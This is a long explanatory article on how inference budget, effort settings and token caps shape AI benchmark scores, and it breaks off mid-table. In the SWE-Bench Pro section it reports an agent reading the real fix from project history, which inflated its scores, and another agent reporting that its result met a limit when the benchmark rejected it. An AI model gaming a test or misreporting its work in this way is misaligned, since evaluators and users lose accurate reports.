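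Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Its coverage, the share of problems it solved in at least one attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.4% with 10,000. They then chose one answer per problem without knowing the solution, either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% correct. On a hard problem, the right answer may appear only once in a thousand attempts, so the most common answer will be a wrong one.

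#### Imperfect checks

Most later work on repeated attempts has dealt with checks that sometimes pass wrong answers. Iyengar derives a formula for the case where the system picks at random among the answers that pass:

chance of submitting a right answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is right and passes the check, and s is the chance that an attempt passes, whether it is right or wrong. As n grows, the right-hand factor approaches 1, so the result approaches but never exceeds a/s, the share of passing answers that are right.

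Suppose the earlier task, with p = 0.02, has a check that passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.02 and s is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.069. With 50 attempts, there is still a 64% chance that at least one is right, but only a 28% chance that the system submits a right answer. Unlimited attempts would raise the second figure to 29%.

Adding more checkers may not solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On another set of mathematics problems, MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight language-model judges.

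In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark until a solution passed its tests, then ran a much fuller set of tests on the passing solutions. Those from weaker models failed the fuller tests more often. Some of these weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with an unlimited inference budget.

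They also penalized wrong programs, since a hidden bug would do harm in practice. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right one.

Models differ in how well they recognize a successful attempt, as well as in how well they solve tasks themselves. In *Blind Spots* (2026), various models each picked from 32 attempts at command-line tasks by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. Small models were worse than the larger GLM-5.2 at finding the successful attempts, even though small models could produce them. Better selection cannot help when no attempt is right, which was the case for most of the remaining failures in the main software experiment of *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026).

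### Logarithmic returns

In the table of 100 tasks, the score rises by a similar amount each time the budget grows tenfold. Economists and engineers call this logarithmic returns. Going from 19 tasks to 43 took 90 extra attempts per task, and going from 43 to 68 took 900.

Charts often hide how expensive this is. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses such charts in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart on which accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with inference budget. The budget axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the budget by the same factor. On an ordinary axis, the line would have flattened as the budget grew, and the later points would have been too far to the right to fit on the page.

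Ord notes that the required budget often rises this way under brute force, when someone repeatedly tries the same simple approach. Brown and colleagues' curves for repeated attempts also look nearly straight on a logarithmic axis between scores of about 20% and 80%. So a straight line is not evidence that a model's reasoning works better than repeated guessing. Ord guessed that o1's reasoning did, but could not tell from the chart because its budget axis had no numbers.

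Ord would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau than by a curve that only moves to the left. With a leftward shift, the model needs less computation by a constant factor to reach the same score, but each further gain still multiplies the computation required. Comparing two models this way requires curves that cover some of the same budgets. Early results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, did not allow this comparison between o1 and its successor, o3. The high setting of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much computation as the low setting of o1.

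#### Why parallel returns are so limited

Some tasks have a quality score instead of a pass mark, such as how fast a program runs. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum post, gives a short proof that taking the best of k attempts usually has logarithmic returns at most. If X is the quality of one attempt and M(t) is the average of e^(tX), then for any positive t:

expected best of k ≤ (ln k + ln M(t)) / t

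The proof uses the fact that the largest of k positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Once t is fixed, only the ln k term grows with the number of attempts. If quality follows a bell curve, choosing the best t limits the expected best of k attempts to √(2 ln k) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.0 for 100 attempts, 3.7 for 1,000 and 4.3 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

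The proof assumes that M(t) is finite, which is false if extraordinarily good attempts are common enough. Returns can then be better, provided someone can recognise those attempts.

A model's score can rise substantially even when returns to extra inference budget are logarithmic. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, on the blog joelbkr, METR researchers recall their work on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research tasks. They expected the curves for models such as o1-preview to flatten quickly, but the line kept rising as they collected more data. That curve was for budget spread over separate attempts, and single attempts did usually plateau. RE-Bench is also a favourable case, because an agent can often see its score as it works and the best attempt is easy to choose.

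#### How serial spending can do better

A model with a serial budget can do anything it could do with a parallel one, since it can make its attempts one after another. It can also improve on earlier work, so the limit for best-of-k does not apply.

Mirtaheri and colleagues built a puzzle in which this makes an extreme difference. The model is given the links of two separate chains of points, listed in random order, and has to say which of two endpoints is on the same chain as a given starting point. The obvious way to solve it is to follow the chain link by link.

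In a simplified version of the puzzle, each reasoning step looks up the neighbours of one point. If each chain has 100 links, one attempt with 99 lookups always finds the answer, while an attempt with 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time. A vote among a million of these short attempts is also right only half the time. Extra budget therefore raises the score from 50% to 100% when it makes a single attempt long enough, but doesn't change the score when it is used to run more short attempts in parallel.

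In a second puzzle, with junctions where the model has to guess the shorter route, the number of short attempts needed to replace one long one grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Experiments with real models fitted the theory. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, making each attempt slightly shorter could require many more attempts.

These puzzles show that long reasoning can beat logarithmic returns, but Mirtaheri and colleagues designed them for that purpose. Serial search can also have logarithmic returns. If a plan has three options at every step, looking one step further ahead triples the work. The forum post points out that returns are logarithmic if each extra step of foresight adds about the same value.

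Other experiments disagree on whether extra tokens are better spent on longer reasoning or on parallel attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on a task with many sequential steps, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, gained only slightly from a vote among parallel answers, but much more from spending the same number of tokens on reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite for three small models on mathematics problems. Making the models continue by adding the word "Wait" to their reasoning could lower accuracy. With 16,000 tokens in total, parallel attempts gave about 22% more accuracy than this method.

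The results do not really conflict. Short attempts at a mathematics problem often succeed, and a vote can combine many of them. But a long procedure requires every step to be right, and a fresh attempt makes no step easier. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished is also a poor test of what it could do with a longer budget of its own.

### How a larger budget goes to waste

#### Repeated errors without feedback

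Extra serial compute works well when the model gets new information along the way. If it only rereads its own answer, it may repeat the same mistake. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three methods in which models revise earlier answers without outside feedback. In one, the model criticises its latest answer and then rewrites it.

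The experiments tested each method with three models on three benchmarks of mathematics and games. An average of 53.8% of runs across the 27 combinations got stuck within the first four rounds, meaning they had reached a set of similar answers and were unlikely to leave it. The share ranged from 23% to 89%.

Getting stuck is a problem only if the answer is wrong. To find out how often that happened, the researchers compared pairs of stuck runs that had used the same method and model on the same question. In 15.4% of the pairs, one run was stuck among only wrong answers, while the other run's answers included a right one. At least 7.7% of the stuck runs were therefore wrong even though the model could have reached a right answer.

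Switching between two different models during a run reduced the share of runs that got stuck early by 21.2 percentage points. It also found a right answer for a larger share of problems than the same number of parallel attempts did, by 3.3 percentage points. This is probably because one model may not get stuck on the same answer as the other.

#### Stopping early

A larger budget can raise an agent's score only if the agent uses it. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours and one GPU to train a language model to do well on a given benchmark. The METR researchers on joelbkr point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, but the shorter runs might not have improved with more time, since an agent may continue because its work is going well. Reporting only the ten-hour limit still overstates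 how long these agents worked.

#### Leaving a right answer behind

A model can also consider the right answer and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, a pattern they call inverse scaling.

They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" version, they asked for a particular amount using token budgets such as 1,024 or 4,096 and phrases such as "think harder". In the "natural" version, they let the model answer each question five times, ranked the answers by length, and compared the short ones with the long ones.

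In one task, models had to answer a trivial question surrounded by distractions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The distractions might be irrelevant probabilities. The correct answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less. In the reasoning that the researchers could read, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

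In a variant that imitated famous puzzles, one question stated that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. Models tended to recognise the birthday paradox and start on its complicated solution. When the researchers added more distractions, o3 did better, probably because the paradox became harder to recognise.

Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. This shift largely disappeared when the prompt included 8 or 16 example students with their real grades.

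On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 all did worse in their longer answers when no length was requested. Results were mixed when the length was controlled. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the requested length increased.

In the natural version, a model may write a long answer because it has already gone wrong. The controlled version is better evidence of whether extra reasoning itself does harm, and there the effect was less consistent. Gema and colleagues also found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that a score curve can slope downwards, but give little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use.

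### What a higher effort setting buys

For many users, the reasoning-effort setting is the main control over inference budget. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at several effort settings each. The single-question benchmarks were AIME 2026, with 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate-level science questions. The agent benchmarks were 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro. For each model, only the effort setting changed, while the tasks, prompts and scaffold stayed the same.

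The table shows the percentage right for two of the models. GPT-5.6-luna is much cheaper to run than GPT-5.6-sol.

| Model and benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, AIME | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, AIME | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
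| GPT-5.6-sol, SWE-Bench Pro, original | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

More effort usually raises a model's score, but the size of the gain varies widely. On AIME, GPT-5.6-sol is close to its plateau at low effort, while GPT-5.6-luna gains another 21 points beyond its low-effort score. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-luna's score was still rising at the highest setting tested.

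#### Tasks lost at higher effort

GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved. All eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest, even when their total went up.

Chance can explain most of the apparent harm from extra reasoning. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting. If a model solves a task half the time at either setting, it will succeed at the lower setting and fail at the higher one in a quarter of comparisons. When the researchers ran each task four times on another benchmark, such losses occurred about as often as chance would predict. A drop from 76 to 73 therefore does not show that extra high effort is worse than high effort.

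A higher inference setting improves the odds of success on average, but it does not guarantee success on every task that a lower setting can solve, which matters to someone who runs a task only once.

#### Different methods at different settings

The two bottom rows of the table show a clearer problem. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the files an agent receives can include the project's history, which may contain the real fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort.

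Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. GPT-5.6-sol's score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as at low effort. The test had only 44 tasks, so this does not prove that effort made no difference. Some other models still gained from more effort, including Kimi K3, which went from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at its maximum. But much of GPT-5.6-sol's apparent improvement in programming probably came from searching more thoroughly for the answer.

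Agents also checked their own work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Extra checks don't help if they test the wrong thing. On one task, GPT-5.6-sol passed at low effort. At its highest setting, it reported that its result met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's test rejected the result.

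#### Cost and when to retry

Higher effort costs more even on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks the model solved at every setting, where extra effort could not have improved the result. The most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. For GPT-5.6-sol on the original SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, and the number of calls to the model nearly doubled.

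Switching reasoning off did not always save money. In one comparison, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, because it made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4. The agent reread its growing history at every extra call, which cost more than it saved on reasoning tokens.

The researchers recommend starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only if an outside check finds that the answer is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol had a success rate of 88.6% with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used its highest setting, and the cost was 17.4% lower. The comparison favours the retry method, which gets two attempts and learns whether the first one passed. Users can't apply the method without a reliable check. When the models had to choose a setting from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than a random choice.

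The effect of extra inference budget also varies by model on other benchmarks. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical systems from images, going from low to high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on stress in transparent materials, though each topic had only ten cases. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement in agents that run experiments, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored low.

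## Scores measured with too small a budget

A battery maker that tested only at fast discharge would understate the capacity available to anyone who drains the battery slowly. AI testers make a similar error when they cut a model off before it has finished.

### An experiment with large token caps

McFadyen and colleagues tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks: TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. They also reused earlier results from two sets of hacking tests, one with ten models and the other with five.

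Each model attempted every task on the five main benchmarks ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. The models could run code on the software and mathematics tasks but had no tools for the medical conversations or the expert questions.

An attempt of several million tokens doesn't fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The smallest window among these models was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold had the model summarise its earlier turns and continue from the summary.

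After each answer, the scaffold asked the model either to refine it or to try something substantially different. Attempts with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. Attempts without feedback continued until the tokens ran out or another language model judged that the model being tested had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. The researchers left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because a model with unlimited tries could go through all the options.

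The score curves come from these long attempts. An attempt that first reached a right answer after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget and a success at every larger one, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. The curves therefore can never fall, and the experiment could not have detected the harm from long reasoning that Gema and colleagues found.

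### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues measured what the larger caps added by comparing each cap with the budget in published tests, using the top of the range where published budgets vary. The table shows the average gain for the six models, with and without feedback combined. The ± figures appear to be the spread between models. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets, so that gains can be compared whether the budgets differ by a factor of 1.4 or 600.

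| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
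| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench score rose 1.3 points with a cap only 37% above the usual budget. Per tenfold increase in budget, that is a larger gain than on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing.

On Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, the spread across models is nearly as large as the gain. Some models must have gained well over 12 points and others very little, and the newer ones generally gained more.

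The FrontierMath result is also the least certain. It is based on only 12 problems, so each is worth about 8 points, and the average gain is about one and a half problems. The problems are public, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 questions, gives better evidence that the usual budget can be too small.

### Why another summary gives 25%

Readers may be confused if they compare these figures with those in *More compute, more capability*, a blog post from AISI, where the researchers work. The post reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and by about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks.

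Most of the difference comes from the starting point. The blog post measures gains from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the usual range for both software benchmarks, while the table measures them from the top of that range. The table's gains therefore exclude the many tasks that models solve between 1 million and 7 million tokens.

The blog post also doesn't say whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. A relative increase fits the other results better. On FrontierMath, the six models averaged 62.5% at the cap after gaining 11.7 points, so they started from about 51%. That is a relative increase of 23%, close to the blog's 22%. If the software figure is relative too, the models' average on TerminalBench rose 13 points, from about 53% to about 66% at the cap.

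For TerminalBench, 1 million tokens is probably the fairer starting point. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that models used about 1 million tokens in 10 minutes, the shortest time limit, and 7.3 million in 3.3 hours, the longest. Half the tasks have a limit of 15 minutes or less, so models in a published run use far fewer than 7.3 million tokens on most tasks.

Whether a SWE-Bench Pro score was measured with too small a budget depends on the run's turn limit. Some published runs allowed 250 turns, and raising that limit would improve their scores by almost nothing. The benchmark's original paper allowed 50 turns, which correspond to about 473,000 tokens, less than the budget at which the blog starts.

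### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if its final stretch, from half the cap to the cap, rose at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. By this measure:

- All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.
- On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened early, while most later ones kept improving for longer.
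- No model flattened on Humanity's Last Exam before the usual 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of the six did so before 5 million, and only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving.
- SWE-Bench Pro had no clear pattern, with most curves near the threshold.
- All six models flattened on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens.

A larger token budget would therefore not raise a published HealthBench score much. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A model in a medical conversation has no code to run. The grading might also hide some improvement.

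A curve can flatten even when the model has not used its whole budget. Without feedback, more than 90% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating its answer. On TerminalBench, 34.5% of attempts ran out of tokens. So the plateau on SWE-Bench Pro is mostly due to these models running out of new answers in this scaffold. Another scaffold, or a model that keeps finding new approaches, might use the remaining tokens.

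### Several answers per attempt

Published tests usually accept one answer per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared the success rate for the first answer with the rate when any answer in the attempt could earn credit. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, they counted a score above the median of 0.38 as a success.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Answers needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
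|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, extra answers added about 14 points on average, while extra tokens added 0.3. These results are compatible because a model can give several answers within the usual token budget. The score curves already include those extra answers at the usual budget, so the difference in scores between a typical published test and this one is larger than the gain from tokens alone.

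The HealthBench figure is probably too high. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, graded the answers, and its scores were noisy. Where two stronger models roughly agreed on a score, GPT-4o-mini's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. This test uses the highest of several scores, which is more likely to contain an upward error. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go up about as often as down, but that reasoning applies to an average, not to the highest score.

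Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem. In a check against the stronger models, GPT-4o-mini accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 12% of the right ones, so the true success rates may be a little higher.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

The same budget also allows either one long attempt or ten attempts with a tenth of the tokens each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's cap and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

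| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total budget from which ten attempts do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

An agent has to read the code and try things out before it can fix a bug, so if a small budget is split across ten attempts, each may run out before the agent makes progress. An expert question needs no such preparation, so fresh attempts start to help at much smaller budgets. A tester who allows only one attempt may therefore underestimate a model on Humanity's Last Exam, even with 5 million tokens.

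The comparison holds the token allowance equal, but not the number of tokens the models used. A single attempt at an expert question often ended with tokens left over, because the model was repeating itself. Ten fresh attempts probably used more of the budget. The figures for ten attempts also measure coverage, which is whether at least one attempt was correct, so a user would still have to pick out the right answer.

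### Does feedback inflate the gains?

Someone who asks a hard question usually can't tell the model whether its answer is right, so critics could argue that the gains from a larger budget are artificial. The results without feedback allow a direct test:

| Benchmark | Gain from extra tokens, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.5 | 8.3 |
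| TerminalBench | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The objection holds for Humanity's Last Exam, where feedback nearly doubles the gain, so 8 points is the better estimate for a user without an answer key. On FrontierMath, the gain hardly depends on feedback.

Even without feedback, a model got credit if any of its answers was right. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered most success rates but did not change McFadyen and colleagues' findings on larger budgets and parallel attempts. Giving credit for any right answer therefore seems to raise scores at all budgets more than it exaggerates the effect of budget. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers reversed much of the drop in success rates on some benchmarks.

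A benchmark run without feedback could underestimate what the user would get on work with a reliable check, such as software tests or formal proofs.

### Cyber tasks solved only at large budgets

The clearest evidence that usual budgets are too small comes from hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes how AISI and the company Irregular ran some of their private tests with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

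Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. Older models improved too, but those released in November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens.

AISI acknowledges that the samples were too small for precise success rates. But later data from McFadyen and colleagues fit the pattern. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

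Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60, but testers need many of them. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model.

Irregular proposed dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes to decide when a larger budget stops being worthwhile. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that this cost per success was high at small budgets, where few attempts succeeded. It fell as the budget grew, then rose again as more of the tokens went to attempts that had already failed beyond recovery. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants results at a low price, but a tester looking for a model's highest score would need a larger one, because the score is still rising at that point.

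#### Why the longest tasks suffer first

A token cap lowers the chance of success more on some tasks than on others. AISI found that tasks that take skilled people longer also need more tokens from an agent, both in its hacking tests and in METR's software tasks. This held even when counting only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasted tokens can't fully explain the pattern.

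Suppose an agent needs 2 million tokens for every hour that a task takes a person. It can finish tasks of up to 75 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, and up to 25 hours with 50 million. If a benchmark has 90 tasks shorter than an hour and 10 longer than five hours, the smaller budget lowers the agent's score by at most 10 points, even though it prevents the agent from finishing any of the long tasks.

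For this reason, a small cap can distort a time horizon much more than a percentage score. AISI estimated the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

To make these estimates, the researchers cut off recorded attempts at different points and counted any later success as a failure. METR's warning about this method applies here too. An agent told it has only 2.5 million tokens might use them more sparingly than one with 50 million, so 2 hours may be too low an estimate for a real run with the small budget. A higher estimate would narrow the gap between the two horizons but probably not close it, because even the most efficient successful attempts at some tasks used more than 2.5 million tokens.

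AISI also has a much longer test, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have recorded only failures and might have concluded that no current model could complete the test.

### Projects that take people days or weeks

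On some long tasks, models get much less money or time than people would. METR researchers on the blog joelbkr list several examples:

- PaperBench asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. People with PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent in the original study, but they had four times as long.
- WeirdML has 19 unusual machine learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in wages, while an agent spends at most a few dollars per run.
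- PostTrainBench compares models that agents have trained in 10 hours with versions from the models' own developers, whose training cost far more.

The short time limit on PaperBench made sense when OpenAI introduced the benchmark in April 2025, because the best models then stopped improving after a few hours. The METR researchers expect that models from a year later could use much more time, but they give no results from longer runs on PaperBench or WeirdML to confirm this.

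The evidence from RE-Bench is stronger because it includes more data and shows that scores kept rising with the number of separate attempts. Single attempts usually levelled off, but a simple scaffold could run several in turn and keep the best.

On PostTrainBench, a longer time limit might not help agents that already stop before the limit. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives each agent a base model, which has had general pretraining but not the post-training that prepares a model for particular uses. The agent has internet access but no starter code or training data, so it has to collect data, choose a training method and do the post-training itself. The overall score averages results for four base models and seven benchmarks.

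*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) has results for newer agents under the same 10-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.9% in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, and Grok 4.5 scored 23.5% in the Cursor scaffold. Because the agents were tested at only one time limit, these results can't show whether either would have scored higher with another 10 hours.

#### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR designed the *MirrorCode* benchmark to avoid small budgets. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs range from small command-line utilities to software for cryptography and biology. The agent can read the documentation, run the original program and test its own version. The new program counts as a solution only if it passes every test, including an average of 34% that the agent never sees.

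Many software benchmarks limit the cost of each task to between $1 and $10. On MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they did not strictly solve the task. Still, a $10 cap would have stopped the work after about 4% of the spending.

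When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* lists GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%.

Models failed some tasks even with a generous budget. No model had solved any of the large programs at launch, so one attempt at one of the largest, which took 19 days and cost $2,600, presumably failed. Even when models failed a task, they usually passed at least 90% of its tests. The current leaderboard limits each attempt to 10 billion tokens and seven days, a little more than a third of the time the 19-day run took.

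The original programs in MirrorCode are open source, so models may have seen their code in training, a weakness that a larger budget can't fix. Epoch AI screened for memorised programs and found that models solved some that the screen didn't flag and failed some that it did. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the results, though it may have helped with some.

### Models released since summer 2026

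Newer models can still gain from larger budgets. Induction Labs published a benchmark called FrontierML on 13 October 2026, with 21 long tasks. Each agent has 12 hours on a computer and a fixed sum to spend on computation and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) gives these scores:

| Model | $10 | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
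| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gained about 3 points per doubling of the budget, both between $10 and $50 and between $50 and $200, with no sign of a plateau at $200. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained just under 1 point per doubling. The budget can pay for training new models as well as inference, so part of these gains may come from better training runs rather than more thinking by the agent.

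Gains from a higher effort setting look smaller on some professional tasks. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) includes results for PRBench, a benchmark of finance and law. Going from low to extra high effort raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 52.1% to 55.4% and GPT-6.2 Sol's from 37.0% to 40.2%. Both models cost about four times as much at the higher setting. Each score has a standard error of 1.1 or 1.2 points, so these gains are barely distinguishable from chance.

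Noeri sells competing models, so it has a reason to make these two look weak, but that matters less when comparing the same model at different settings. A more important limit is that results at different effort settings don't show how a model would do with more attempts or a much longer attempt.

The best models have little left to gain on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, at maximum reasoning effort, scored 87% on the benchmark's three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. A larger budget could add at most 13 points, so the six older models' average gain of 12 points is weak evidence of how much newer models would gain.

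Harder benchmarks may make small budgets a problem again. *Frontier-Bench* (Bharadwaj, Romero Calvo and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a successor to TerminalBench with harder command-line tasks. If these tasks also take people longer, they will probably need more tokens, and a cap that was adequate for TerminalBench could be too low.

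## Scores measured with a larger budget than users get

The solar battery advertised as "95Ah @ 100Hr" delivers 79 ampere-hours to a buyer who empties it in 10 hours. AI scores can similarly overstate what a customer gets, because a developer may test a model at its highest effort setting, or with many attempts per task, while the customer may use the default settings and try once.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

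In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, test a preview of o3 on 100 private tasks. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the preview at two sample budgets. It scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

At $80 per million tokens, the smaller run cost $26 per task and the larger one $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. The larger run cost $456,000 in total, over the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, so only the smaller run's score of 75.7% qualified.

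OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the new scores on the private tasks:

| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples | 87.5% |
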